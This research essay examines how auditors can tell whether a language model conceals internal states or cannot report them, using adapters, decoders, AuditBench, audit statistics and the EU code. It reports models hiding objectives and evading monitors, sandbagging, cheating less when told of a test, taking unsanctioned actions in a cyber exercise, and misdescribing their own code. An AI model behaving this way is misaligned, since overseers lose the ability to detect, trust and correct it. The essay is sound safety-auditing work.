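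But a state with no route to the model's answer shouldn't change that answer, and adding pain did change it somewhat. When Ferrara made the adapted Qwen2.5-7B choose between pain and fear, it chose pain in 59.2% of trials from the text alone and 45.8% with a strong pain vector. Without the adapter, the model named pain after 15.2% of its harmful button choices when it saw only the transcript, and after 5.8% when Ferrara added the vector back. General disruption seems a simpler explanation for these drops than secrecy, though they look a little like suppression. The effect isn't specific to pain. Across 162 two-way comparisons like the one between pain and fear, 6 moved towards the injected state and 20 moved away from it.

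Default denial is partly a matter of how readily a model says "yes". Gondil measured this for refusals with the criterion, c, which uses the same hit rate and false-positive rate as d′:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the model leans towards "no". If default denial were the only problem, c would be high and d′ would still be well above zero. A model that can't report the state has a d′ of about zero, whatever its c.

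Gemma fits the description of default denial. It had no false positives before Macar and colleagues removed its refusal direction, so its original d′ can't be calculated exactly. If the true false-positive rate was one in a thousand, d′ was about 1.85, compared with 1.81 after the edit. The edit may have made Gemma more likely to say "yes" without making it better at detecting injections.

In the Qwen coding model, by contrast, the document about introspection did more than overcome a reluctance to say "yes", which would have changed only c. If we treat the model's average probabilities of "yes" as hit and false-positive rates, the document lowered c from 2.8 to 1.3 and also raised d′ from about 0.1 to 2.2. The low initial d′ means that the model hardly used the information when it was asked the bare question.

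Getting past a denial doesn't always reveal much. Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave almost constant denials when asked how often they would give in to pushback or misuse a tool. Asking which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour raised the average correlation between the models' answers and their actual behaviour from 0.04 to 0.22. But a direct question about AI agents in general reached 0.16, so much of the improvement probably came from general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also tried the list experiment from survey research, in which respondents say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which. This should have helped if the models knew about the behaviour and were reluctant to admit it, but it recovered nothing where direct questions had failed.

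A model that keeps a secret is more selective about what it won't discuss. The secret-word model will talk about most words, and GPT-4.1 will describe its ordinary job but not its hidden one. More than one block can also act at once, as the refusal and the suppressed English word apparently did in the secret-word model.

### The error each threshold invites

Plain prompting overcomes none of these causes, so an examiner who relies on it can mistake concealment for inability. When questioned, a finished AuditBench model gives much the same denial whether it could once describe its habit or never could.

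Adversarial prompting can get past a denial or a refusal. It doesn't change the weights, so it is unlikely to give the model an ability to report that it lacked, unless the examiner puts the answer or many worked examples into the prompt. A success that outperforms its controls is therefore good evidence that the model was able to report the state. Without controls, the usual mistake is to treat an absent state as a concealed one, as Boris did. A related problem is that Claude, after a prefilled confession, often named the decoy instead of its real secret.

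Light fine-tuning can remove either kind of block, but it can also give the model a new way to produce the report. An examiner who trains a model on labelled reports may therefore mistake inability for concealment. The training may also change the behaviour she is asking about, as Blandfort and Pawar's did, so that the model's reports partly describe its earlier behaviour. Li and colleagues avoided this problem, since GPT-4.1 completed its hidden objectives and evaded the monitor about as often after their training as before.

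Failed training can also mislead an examiner. Ferrara first tried to teach Llama to report injected states by choosing a letter from a list whose order changed on every task. In two runs, the model learned so little that its accuracy without any vector was 5% in one and 12.5% in the other. When it could answer with the state's name instead, it classified every trained state correctly. An examiner who had tried only letters might have decided that Llama couldn't learn to report these states.

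A decoder can find a state that has no route to the model's own words, so finding the state doesn't show that the model could report it. If a model answers "no" and a decoder finds the state, the model may be unable to report it, may deny such things by default, or may be concealing it. The two results are compatible, and if the decoder is right, they show that the state is present but not which of these explanations is correct.

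### Did training reveal the report or create it?

Five tests help to answer this. The table applies them to the four cases in which researchers used training to get reports.

| Test | GPT-4.1's objectives | AuditBench habits | Concepts in Gemma | Injected pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the reports extend to untrained states? | Yes | Often | Yes | Hardly |
| Is a very small change enough? | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Unknown |
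| Did the training labels leave out the answer? | Yes | Yes, but some habits were similar | Yes, for new concepts | No |
| Are false reports rare without the state? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did an earlier version report freely? | Unknown | Some did | No | Unknown |

Transfer to untrained states is stronger evidence that training didn't create the reports when the new states are very different from the old ones. GPT-4.1 was trained to admit factual mistakes and then also admitted hidden objectives, which are very different. Gemma was trained to report some injected concepts and then reported others, but a model could do that with a newly learned skill for detecting injections. Failure to transfer suggests that training created the reports but doesn't prove it, since Ferrara's adapter may just have learned to avoid the untrained names.

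A small change, such as the single vector that Macar and colleagues trained for Gemma, is good evidence of an existing route. But that vector may have done more than remove a block, because only making a model readier to say "yes" would normally produce some false positives, and there were none. We learn less from a large change, since a small one might have worked as well. Ferrara trained a rank-16 adapter for 960 updates and acknowledges that it could have created the computation behind the reports.

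If the training labels leave out the answer, they can't have supplied it. This is the clearest difference between GPT-4.1 and the pain adapter. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter falls in between. Its labels described other models' habits, and the researchers took care to remove giveaways, for example by rewriting training examples that stated outright the rule a model was following. But an adapter trained on hundreds of habits can still produce a plausible guess about a new one.

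Testing an adapter on models that lack the state is informative mainly when it produces false reports. The introspection adapter made models claim habits they didn't have, so training must have supplied some of its answers. The pain adapter made no such errors in Ferrara's tests, but a perfect detector built from scratch wouldn't make any either. A low false-positive rate therefore shows that the reports track the state, but it doesn't show that the model could have given them before the adapter was trained.

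The most direct evidence that a model's reports are blocked is an earlier version that reported freely, as some AuditBench models did. The lack of such a version is much weaker evidence that the model is unable to report. Preference training seems to create the ability to detect injections, and if refusal training blocks the reports at around the same time, no version may ever have the ability without the block.

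That explains why Gemma fails the last test while passing the others. The earlier confessions and the adapter's false reports support opposite conclusions about the AuditBench habits, but the same adapter can both reveal habits and invent them. It is better to apply the tests to individual reports. A correct report deserves more trust if it comes from a model that used to confess than if it comes from one that never did.

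The tests suggest that the pain report was created, but they don't settle the question. Ferrara proposes a more direct experiment that would record how the injected state changes the activations where the model forms its report, then copy that change into reports made without the vector. Doing the same with the trained model would show whether the copied change is enough to produce a report at all.

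### Information that is present but not usable

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describe how information can be present but inaccessible, using the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. Shannon's information theory still counts them as highly informative about the opponent's plans, because it ignores limits on computation and unlimited computation could decrypt them.

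Let X be what an observer sees, Y what she wants to know and V the set of prediction rules she is able to use. A rule f gives each possible answer y a probability f[x](y) after seeing x. Her remaining uncertainty is what the best of her rules leaves:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all rules f in V

The usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

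I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

For self-report, X is the model's activations, Y is the state and V is whatever the elicitation budget allows. If the state is pain half the time and sadness the other half, there is one bit of uncertainty about it. Ferrara's probes, which are 98 to 100% accurate, recover most of that bit, while the untrained models' own answers recover almost none of it from the same activations.

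In Shannon's theory, processing data can't increase the information it contains about anything else. Xu and colleagues point out that processing can increase the usable information, as decryption does. Fine-tuning may similarly turn a pattern that the model's later layers couldn't use into one they can. In that case, the state was present all along, but the model couldn't have reported it before the training.

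They also show that usable information can be estimated from a limited sample. The bound on the error shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for more complex sets of rules, so an examiner who uses a powerful decoder may need more cases than one who uses a simple probe to be confident of the result.

### Telling a reader from a learner

Researchers ran into the same difficulty earlier with probes. A probe that finds grammar in a model's activations might be reading grammar that the model has represented, or it might be learning grammar from the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a comparison with random labels. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy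 on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probes.

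The equivalent for the pain adapter would be to swap the names, so that "music" is the correct answer for pain. If the adapter learned this just as well, its success with the right names would be poor evidence of an existing route from pain to the word "pain". But this comparison is less reliable when a language model acts as its own probe, because the model may be able to learn an arbitrary rule whether or not it already knows a better one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompted model scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had shown the opposite.

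Measuring how hard a rule is to learn helps with this problem. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has to send Bob the labels for data they can both see. She sends the first few without using a model. They then each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next batch in fewer bits. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it early and the whole message is short.

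Accuracy can completely miss how much effort a probe needs to learn its labels. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random parts of speech (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), yet the random labels took far more effort to learn, requiring 302 kilobits to send compared with 173 for the real ones. One layer up, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway and colleagues adapt this idea to the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

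EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new ones. The result measures how much of what the model absorbed is useful beyond the training data. If the labels are random for every example, it is about zero, however well the model memorises them. (Hewitt and Liang's random labels are different, because each word keeps its label and a probe can use that.)

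A single label can still make a large difference. "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which kind of answer is wanted. Similarly, if a model can already either report what it believes or deny it, a few examples may be enough to show it which to do, and each further example adds less. If the model has to be taught the ability, the amount it learns per example can rise at first, as it combines the parts of that ability.

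A model may have to learn the format of an answer as well as its content, which can distort the start of the curve. This would affect self-reports in particular. Llama's trouble with lettered lists shows how much format can matter. The measure also depends on the training method, so comparisons should use the same method throughout.

### The same sum for pain and for confessions

The pain adapter trained on 1,520 examples, each labelled with one of the five possible answers. If all five answers were equally common, each label would carry log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, so together the labels carry at most:

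1,520 × log₂ 5 ≈ 3,530 bits

The real figure is lower because Ferrara included extra examples with no vector, which made "nothing" more common.

By comparison, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to give each of five conditions one of five names, so specifying the correct assignment takes only log₂ 3,125, or about 11.6 bits. The labels could carry about 300 times that much. The adapter also has to learn to recognise each condition in the activations, which takes more information, but the labels have more than enough capacity left for that. Training on them could therefore have taught the model to report pain from scratch.

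Each of Li and colleagues' 770 examples ends with the model saying whether its previous answer was true or false. These admissions carry at most 770 bits, all about answers to factual questions. Suppose a hidden objective favours one of 16 airlines, so that naming it takes 4 bits. The training supplies none of those 4 bits, because its labels would have been the same whichever airline the system prompt named. The airline's name has to come from the system prompt or from what the model did. The false-positive rate of 0 to 1% rules out the possibility that training taught GPT-4.1 to claim a secret whether or not it had one.

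The number of trained parameters can also help distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters start to fall behind full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when they elicit an ability, and at more than 1 bit when they teach one. An adapter like Ferrara's has millions of parameters, so even 3,530 bits is less than 0.01 bits per parameter, which is below both thresholds. To use this test, Ferrara would have to shrink the adapter until it started to fall behind.

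### Is there anything beyond the budget?

A sceptic could say that all this only describes examiners. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", and the definition of "reportable" is relative in the same way. A model can learn to report almost any state that leaves a trace in its activations if it is trained enough, but it can report nothing without any elicitation. On this view, "concealment" and "inability" only distinguish silence that ends after a little elicitation from silence that ends after a lot, and don't describe any further fact about the model.

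The sceptic is right that "could report" is incomplete without a limit on elicitation. But the amount needed depends on the model as well as the examiner, and it can change sharply when only the model changes. Donoway and colleagues took a model that had to be taught a task and first trained it on the underlying skill, for example by teaching it multiplication in a different notation. The model then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the original task. A drop that large is good evidence of a real difference between having an ability and lacking it.

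There may be no precise point where concealment becomes inability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that performance rises along a smooth S-shaped curve as more parameters are trained. Training a hundred or fewer may close half the performance gap, but closing 95% of it takes thousands or tens of thousands. A route may also be partly there, so that a little training helps and more helps further. This seems to be the case for the introspection adapter, since a single vector helped and a full adapter helped much more.

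These measurements come from tasks such as arithmetic and reasoning, and self-reports may not behave the same way. Injected pain would be a good test case. Ferrara could train adapters of increasing size, one series with the right names for the states and another with the names swapped, and compare how many parameters and examples each series needed. If the right names took far fewer to learn, the model probably already had part of a route from the pain state to the word "pain". If both series needed the same number, the training probably built that route.

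## Which threshold a safety audit should use

An auditor facing a release deadline usually can't find out whether training revealed a report or created it, and often she doesn't need to. Suppose an adapter makes a model say that it favours one airline, and she then finds the unmodified model steering customers towards that airline. Whether the model could have described the habit without the adapter hardly affects the release decision, though it matters a great deal if she wants to accuse the model of hiding the habit.

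### Starting from the question

To learn whether a model has a dangerous objective, an auditor should use the largest elicitation budget she has, including fine-tuning and decoders, because missing the objective could be far worse than having to check a false report. She should treat each report only as a lead, since Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter made some models report habits they didn't have, and a decoder can add details of its own. She should follow up the lead on the unmodified model, because fine-tuning may have changed the copy's behaviour as well as its answers.

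Even when an audit has a large budget, giving one investigator every tool can make it less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that acts out prepared scenarios. The agent recognised the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the transcripts. But it found the animal-welfare habit in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them, and its overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Running separate investigations and pooling their leads should avoid some of this loss.

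An auditor who accuses a model of concealment should allow much less elicitation. She has to show that the model could have reported the state under conditions close to those in which it stayed silent. She should keep the same system prompt and tools, and the same weights if possible, and change the conversation only to remove one suspected obstacle, without supplying the answer. If she had to train the model, she also has to run the tests for whether training created the report.

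Those conditions include what the model believes about its situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the experiment measured cheating, not self-report. Still, if one line can change a model's conduct that much, an admission made in an obvious audit is weak evidence about why the model did not volunteer the information during its normal work.

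Investigations of past incidents face the same difficulty. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. An investigator might want to know whether a model in that position realised that it had left the simulation. If she asks at the end of the run, the model answers with the whole transcript in front of it. She would do better to restore the run to the moment before the action and ask then.

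When a company plans to rely on questioning after release, the auditor should test plain prompting, using the released model and the wording that staff or users will use. Success with an adapter is irrelevant if the released model won't have the adapter. Reports that depend on training completed before release still count as plain prompting, because the auditor receives the model already trained. For example, OpenAI's confessions would count if the company released a model trained to produce them.

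Plain answers also need spot checks. peralice looked more closely at runs in which Fable 5.2 had seemed honest, and comparing the model's descriptions of its solutions with its code showed that the numbers differed slightly. The difference was enough to change what the solution did.

### What a clean audit is worth

The most ambitious use of an audit is to certify that a model has nothing to hide. How much a clean result is worth depends on how often the method would have caught a model that did. Let p be the chance of a hidden objective before the audit and s the share of models with such an objective that the method catches. If the method never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean audit is:

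p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

The table is an illustration, and its 10% starting chance and first catch rate are invented. The other catch rates are success rates on AuditBench, with the share of successful runs used as the share of models caught.

| Method and planted models | Caught | Chance left after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| A weak method | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Best AuditBench tool, models trained on conversations | 31.4% | 7.1% |
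| Chat window only, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Introspection adapter, all models | 59% | 4.4% |
| Best AuditBench tool, models trained on documents | 84.6% | 1.7% |

Even the adapter cuts the risk by only a little more than half. To bring a 10% risk down to 1%, the method would have to catch about 91% of models with a hidden objective. To be 95% confident of that, the auditor would need to see it catch 32 independent planted models in a row. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 habits, one base model and one fictional character, so they provide much less evidence than 56 independent cases would.

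The assumption of no false alarms is generous. The AuditBench agent makes ten guesses about every model it examines, so without review it would flag all of them. The calculation assumes that a reviewer checks every guess and rejects all the wrong ones. If the reviewer also rejects a fifth of the right ones, the adapter's catch rate falls from 59% to about 47%, and the remaining chance rises to 5.5%.

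The second and last rows use the same tool. It succeeded on 86.6% of one group of models trained on documents and 82.6% of the other. Together with its overall average of 58.0%, these rates imply a success rate of about 31.4% on the models trained on conversations. A developer who validated the tool only on the models trained on documents, which are easier to audit, could report that a clean audit leaves a 1.7% chance of a problem, when the right figure might be 7.1%. The planted models therefore need to be at least as hard to audit as the real one.

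Nobody knows how hard elicitation is on the real model, so the auditor has to guess, and it seems sensible to guess high. She also needs new planted models for the final measurement, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models that all had the milder training in concealment.

Real cases are also likely to be difficult because some models may be unaware of their hidden behavior. In a personal note on *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), the UK institute's report on auditing and monitoring, Taylor writes that auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is introspectively aware of it, for instance with a prefill or by reading activations, but that models without this awareness are usually much harder to catch. Taylor's examples include isolated backdoors and the most difficult of the institute's own sandbagging models. Self-report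 is least useful in these cases, because the model may be unable to report the behavior at all. An audit that relies only on questioning, however skilled, therefore shouldn't certify that nothing is hidden. The set of models with planted behaviors should include some that can't describe their own behavior, and the auditor will need other methods to find those.

### What one admission is worth

A positive result can be just as easy to overrate. In another illustration, an auditor gives a model a 5% chance of deliberately underperforming. She attaches an introspection adapter and asks one general question, and the model claims to underperform on purpose. With the rates that Shenoy and colleagues found, 33.0% of answers from sandbagging models and 15.8% from others, the chance becomes:

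(0.05 × 0.330) / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 9.9%

The admission roughly doubles her suspicion, but about nine in ten such admissions are still false alarms. She therefore has good reason to run further tests on the model, but very little reason to accuse it of anything.

She may not be able to settle the matter by asking the model again, because answers from one model tend to resemble each other. If answers were independent, five claims of sandbagging in a row would raise the chance to about 68%. But the two rates are shares of answers pooled over models, and one harmless model may claim to sandbag in half its answers because the adapter has taught it that theme, while another never does. Five claims in a row from the first model would mean very little. She needs the spread of rates over many harmless models to see how unusual this model's rate is.

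### The argument for one fixed threshold

If the right threshold depends on the question, auditors must choose one, and people with an interest in the result can abuse that choice. For example, someone could cite the results from plain prompting to claim that the models can't report injected pain, or the results after fine-tuning to claim that they report it perfectly. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing both results can pick the conclusion. A regulator could prevent this by requiring everyone to use the same threshold.

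A common threshold should also make results easier to compare. If one developer only asks questions and another trains an adapter, a difference between their results might come from the models or the methods. A common threshold would limit costs too, because an introspection adapter needs several hundred copies of the base model with planted behaviors, which a small developer may be unable to afford.

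Using a fixed threshold makes models less comparable than it seems, because the same procedure helps some models more than others. The document about introspection, for example, helped Qwen and hurt Llama. A standard prompt would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, at least by what each could do with a prompt that suited it. A fixed threshold would also go out of date as methods improve, and developers would have a strong incentive to train their models to do well only at that threshold.

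The worry about shopping for a favorable result is more serious, but it has a simpler remedy. Auditors can name the question, the threshold and the controls before they see any results, and publish the result for that threshold whatever it is. They can still explore further if they disclose it. For comparisons between developers, a shared set of planted models would be more useful than a shared prompt, since it would show what each audit could catch.

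The cost is harder to avoid. The most expensive methods make sense only for the models that could do the most damage, so auditors need a rule for identifying those models.

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to setting an official elicitation budget. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could begin enforcement from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding access to a model.

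The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers elicitation in an appendix. Signatories must use techniques that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The techniques must minimise the risk that evaluators elicit too little and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and giving the model tools or more computing power while it works. At a minimum, the elicitation must match what relevant misusers could achieve and how people are expected to use the model.

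The second minimum fits an audit of questioning in deployment quite well. The first is meant for capabilities. A criminal who fine-tunes a model wants its skills and cares little about what it would say about itself, so an audit that only matches the criminal's methods may fall far short of what it takes to find a hidden objective.

The code defines elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities, propensities or effects, so that evaluators can measure the full range that is likely attainable. The upper end of that range is what matters for capabilities, but it is a strange thing to measure for propensities, because fine-tuning can give a model almost any habit, including ones no user would ever encounter. Similarly, an examiner who simply tries to get as many confessions as possible ends up with false ones, as Boris did.

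The code's general requirement for rigour covers the controls that would prevent this mistake. Its examples of how to show that a result is sound are adequate sample sizes, statistical power, control of confounding variables and keeping test data out of training. They don't include false-positive rates or planted models, though a conscientious auditor could interpret the requirement as covering both.

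The code also defines deception more broadly than concealment, as any behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the model aims to produce them. A model that denies a state by default would therefore count as deceptive whenever it was in that state. That is reasonable for a rule about risk, since a false "no" misleads people whatever its cause. But finding a model deceptive under the code wouldn't establish that it was keeping a particular secret.

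The code calls for more access than evaluators commonly get. They should have, as appropriate, the model's activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. They should also get relevant training data. This access would let them use any of the four thresholds, although "as appropriate" gives the developer a lot of discretion. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

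Discussion of these rules has so far mostly concerned capabilities. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the appendix with eight developers' methods for testing skills such as hacking.

### What developers published in 2026

Developers describe their own audits in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a test that falls under decoder training or something close to it. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the model's awareness of being tested from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect this awareness to a concrete choice the model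 made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The score includes the causal claim that awareness of a test shaped a choice, and cheema complains that the card hardly estimates how that awareness changes behaviour. A measurement like the comparison with and without a line about a benchmark would help. Without one, the rise to 43% is worrying, but readers can't tell which of the audit's other results to discount, or by how much.

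Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the company's audits to help argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four claims support this argument. They cover experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the actual training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is unlikely or somewhat unlikely. Together they can support "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but one model that hides its aims well could undermine several of them at once. The report lists stronger hidden capabilities and more evaluation awareness than expected among its limitations.

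According to OpenAI's summary of its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor has more trouble noticing misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing in the card that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". That puts s near zero in the formula for a clean audit, so finding no sandbagging leaves the auditor about as worried as before. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's outside work that involves tools. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Lower monitorability would also produce fewer flags, so this result alone doesn't show that Astra misbehaves less.

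Outside testers had some access to these models, though mostly for other purposes. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, which shows more accurately what the model can do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on the model's capabilities and a section on the institute's testing among the contents of the newest Anthropic card. To look for a hidden objective, an outsider would also want to fine-tune the model and read its activations, because a week of chatting with it would not be enough.

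### Training that spoils the evidence

Developers often have good reasons to train how a model answers questions about itself, such as getting it to stop claiming feelings or to admit its mistakes. But if an auditor later asks the same questions, the answers will partly reflect that training.

Training a model to deny having a hidden objective can remove evidence without removing the objective. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of models with a hidden objective would admit to it under plain prompting, and harmless models never would. A denial would then lower the estimated probability that a model has a hidden objective from 10% to about 6.3%. Now suppose a developer, convinced that its models are harmless, trains them all to answer "no". Models with and without a hidden objective would give the same denial, so the estimate would stay at 10%. Sheshadri and colleagues did this to their planted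 models on purpose. A developer could do it by accident if the people who rate answers mark down alarming self-descriptions.

Training a model to report can also produce false confessions, since the model may learn that examiners reward confessing. Rewarding accuracy instead, as OpenAI did, is much better. Even then, the confession is no longer an independent check on the training that shaped it. A model might also learn to be candid only in situations that resemble training. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether this training will carry over to real use, although many thought that with enough effort it could become a central part of oversight.

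Their report recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. The sources they hold back should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones they train on. For example, a developer might train confessions but never reward or penalise a model for how it completes a prefill or for a decoder's output about the model's activations. Any training would still change the weights that produce those activations, so the developer would have to measure the decoder's error rates again afterwards.

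Audit questions also need protection. If a developer records an outside auditor's questions and the model's answers, they can end up in the next round of training, and the next auditor will be asking questions the model has already been trained on. The European Commission's code forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission, which would prevent this if developers comply.

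A catch rate measured on models with planted objectives applies to the release candidate only if those models have had the same training. On AuditBench, the stricter training in concealment removed most of the best tool's advantage on models trained on conversations. A developer's ordinary honesty training might shift the rate just as much, in either direction. It is safest to plant the objectives before the final rounds of training, then put those models through the same rounds as the release candidate. This is expensive, and some planted objectives may not survive, so the developer has to check that each one still affects behaviour before counting a failure to find it as a miss.
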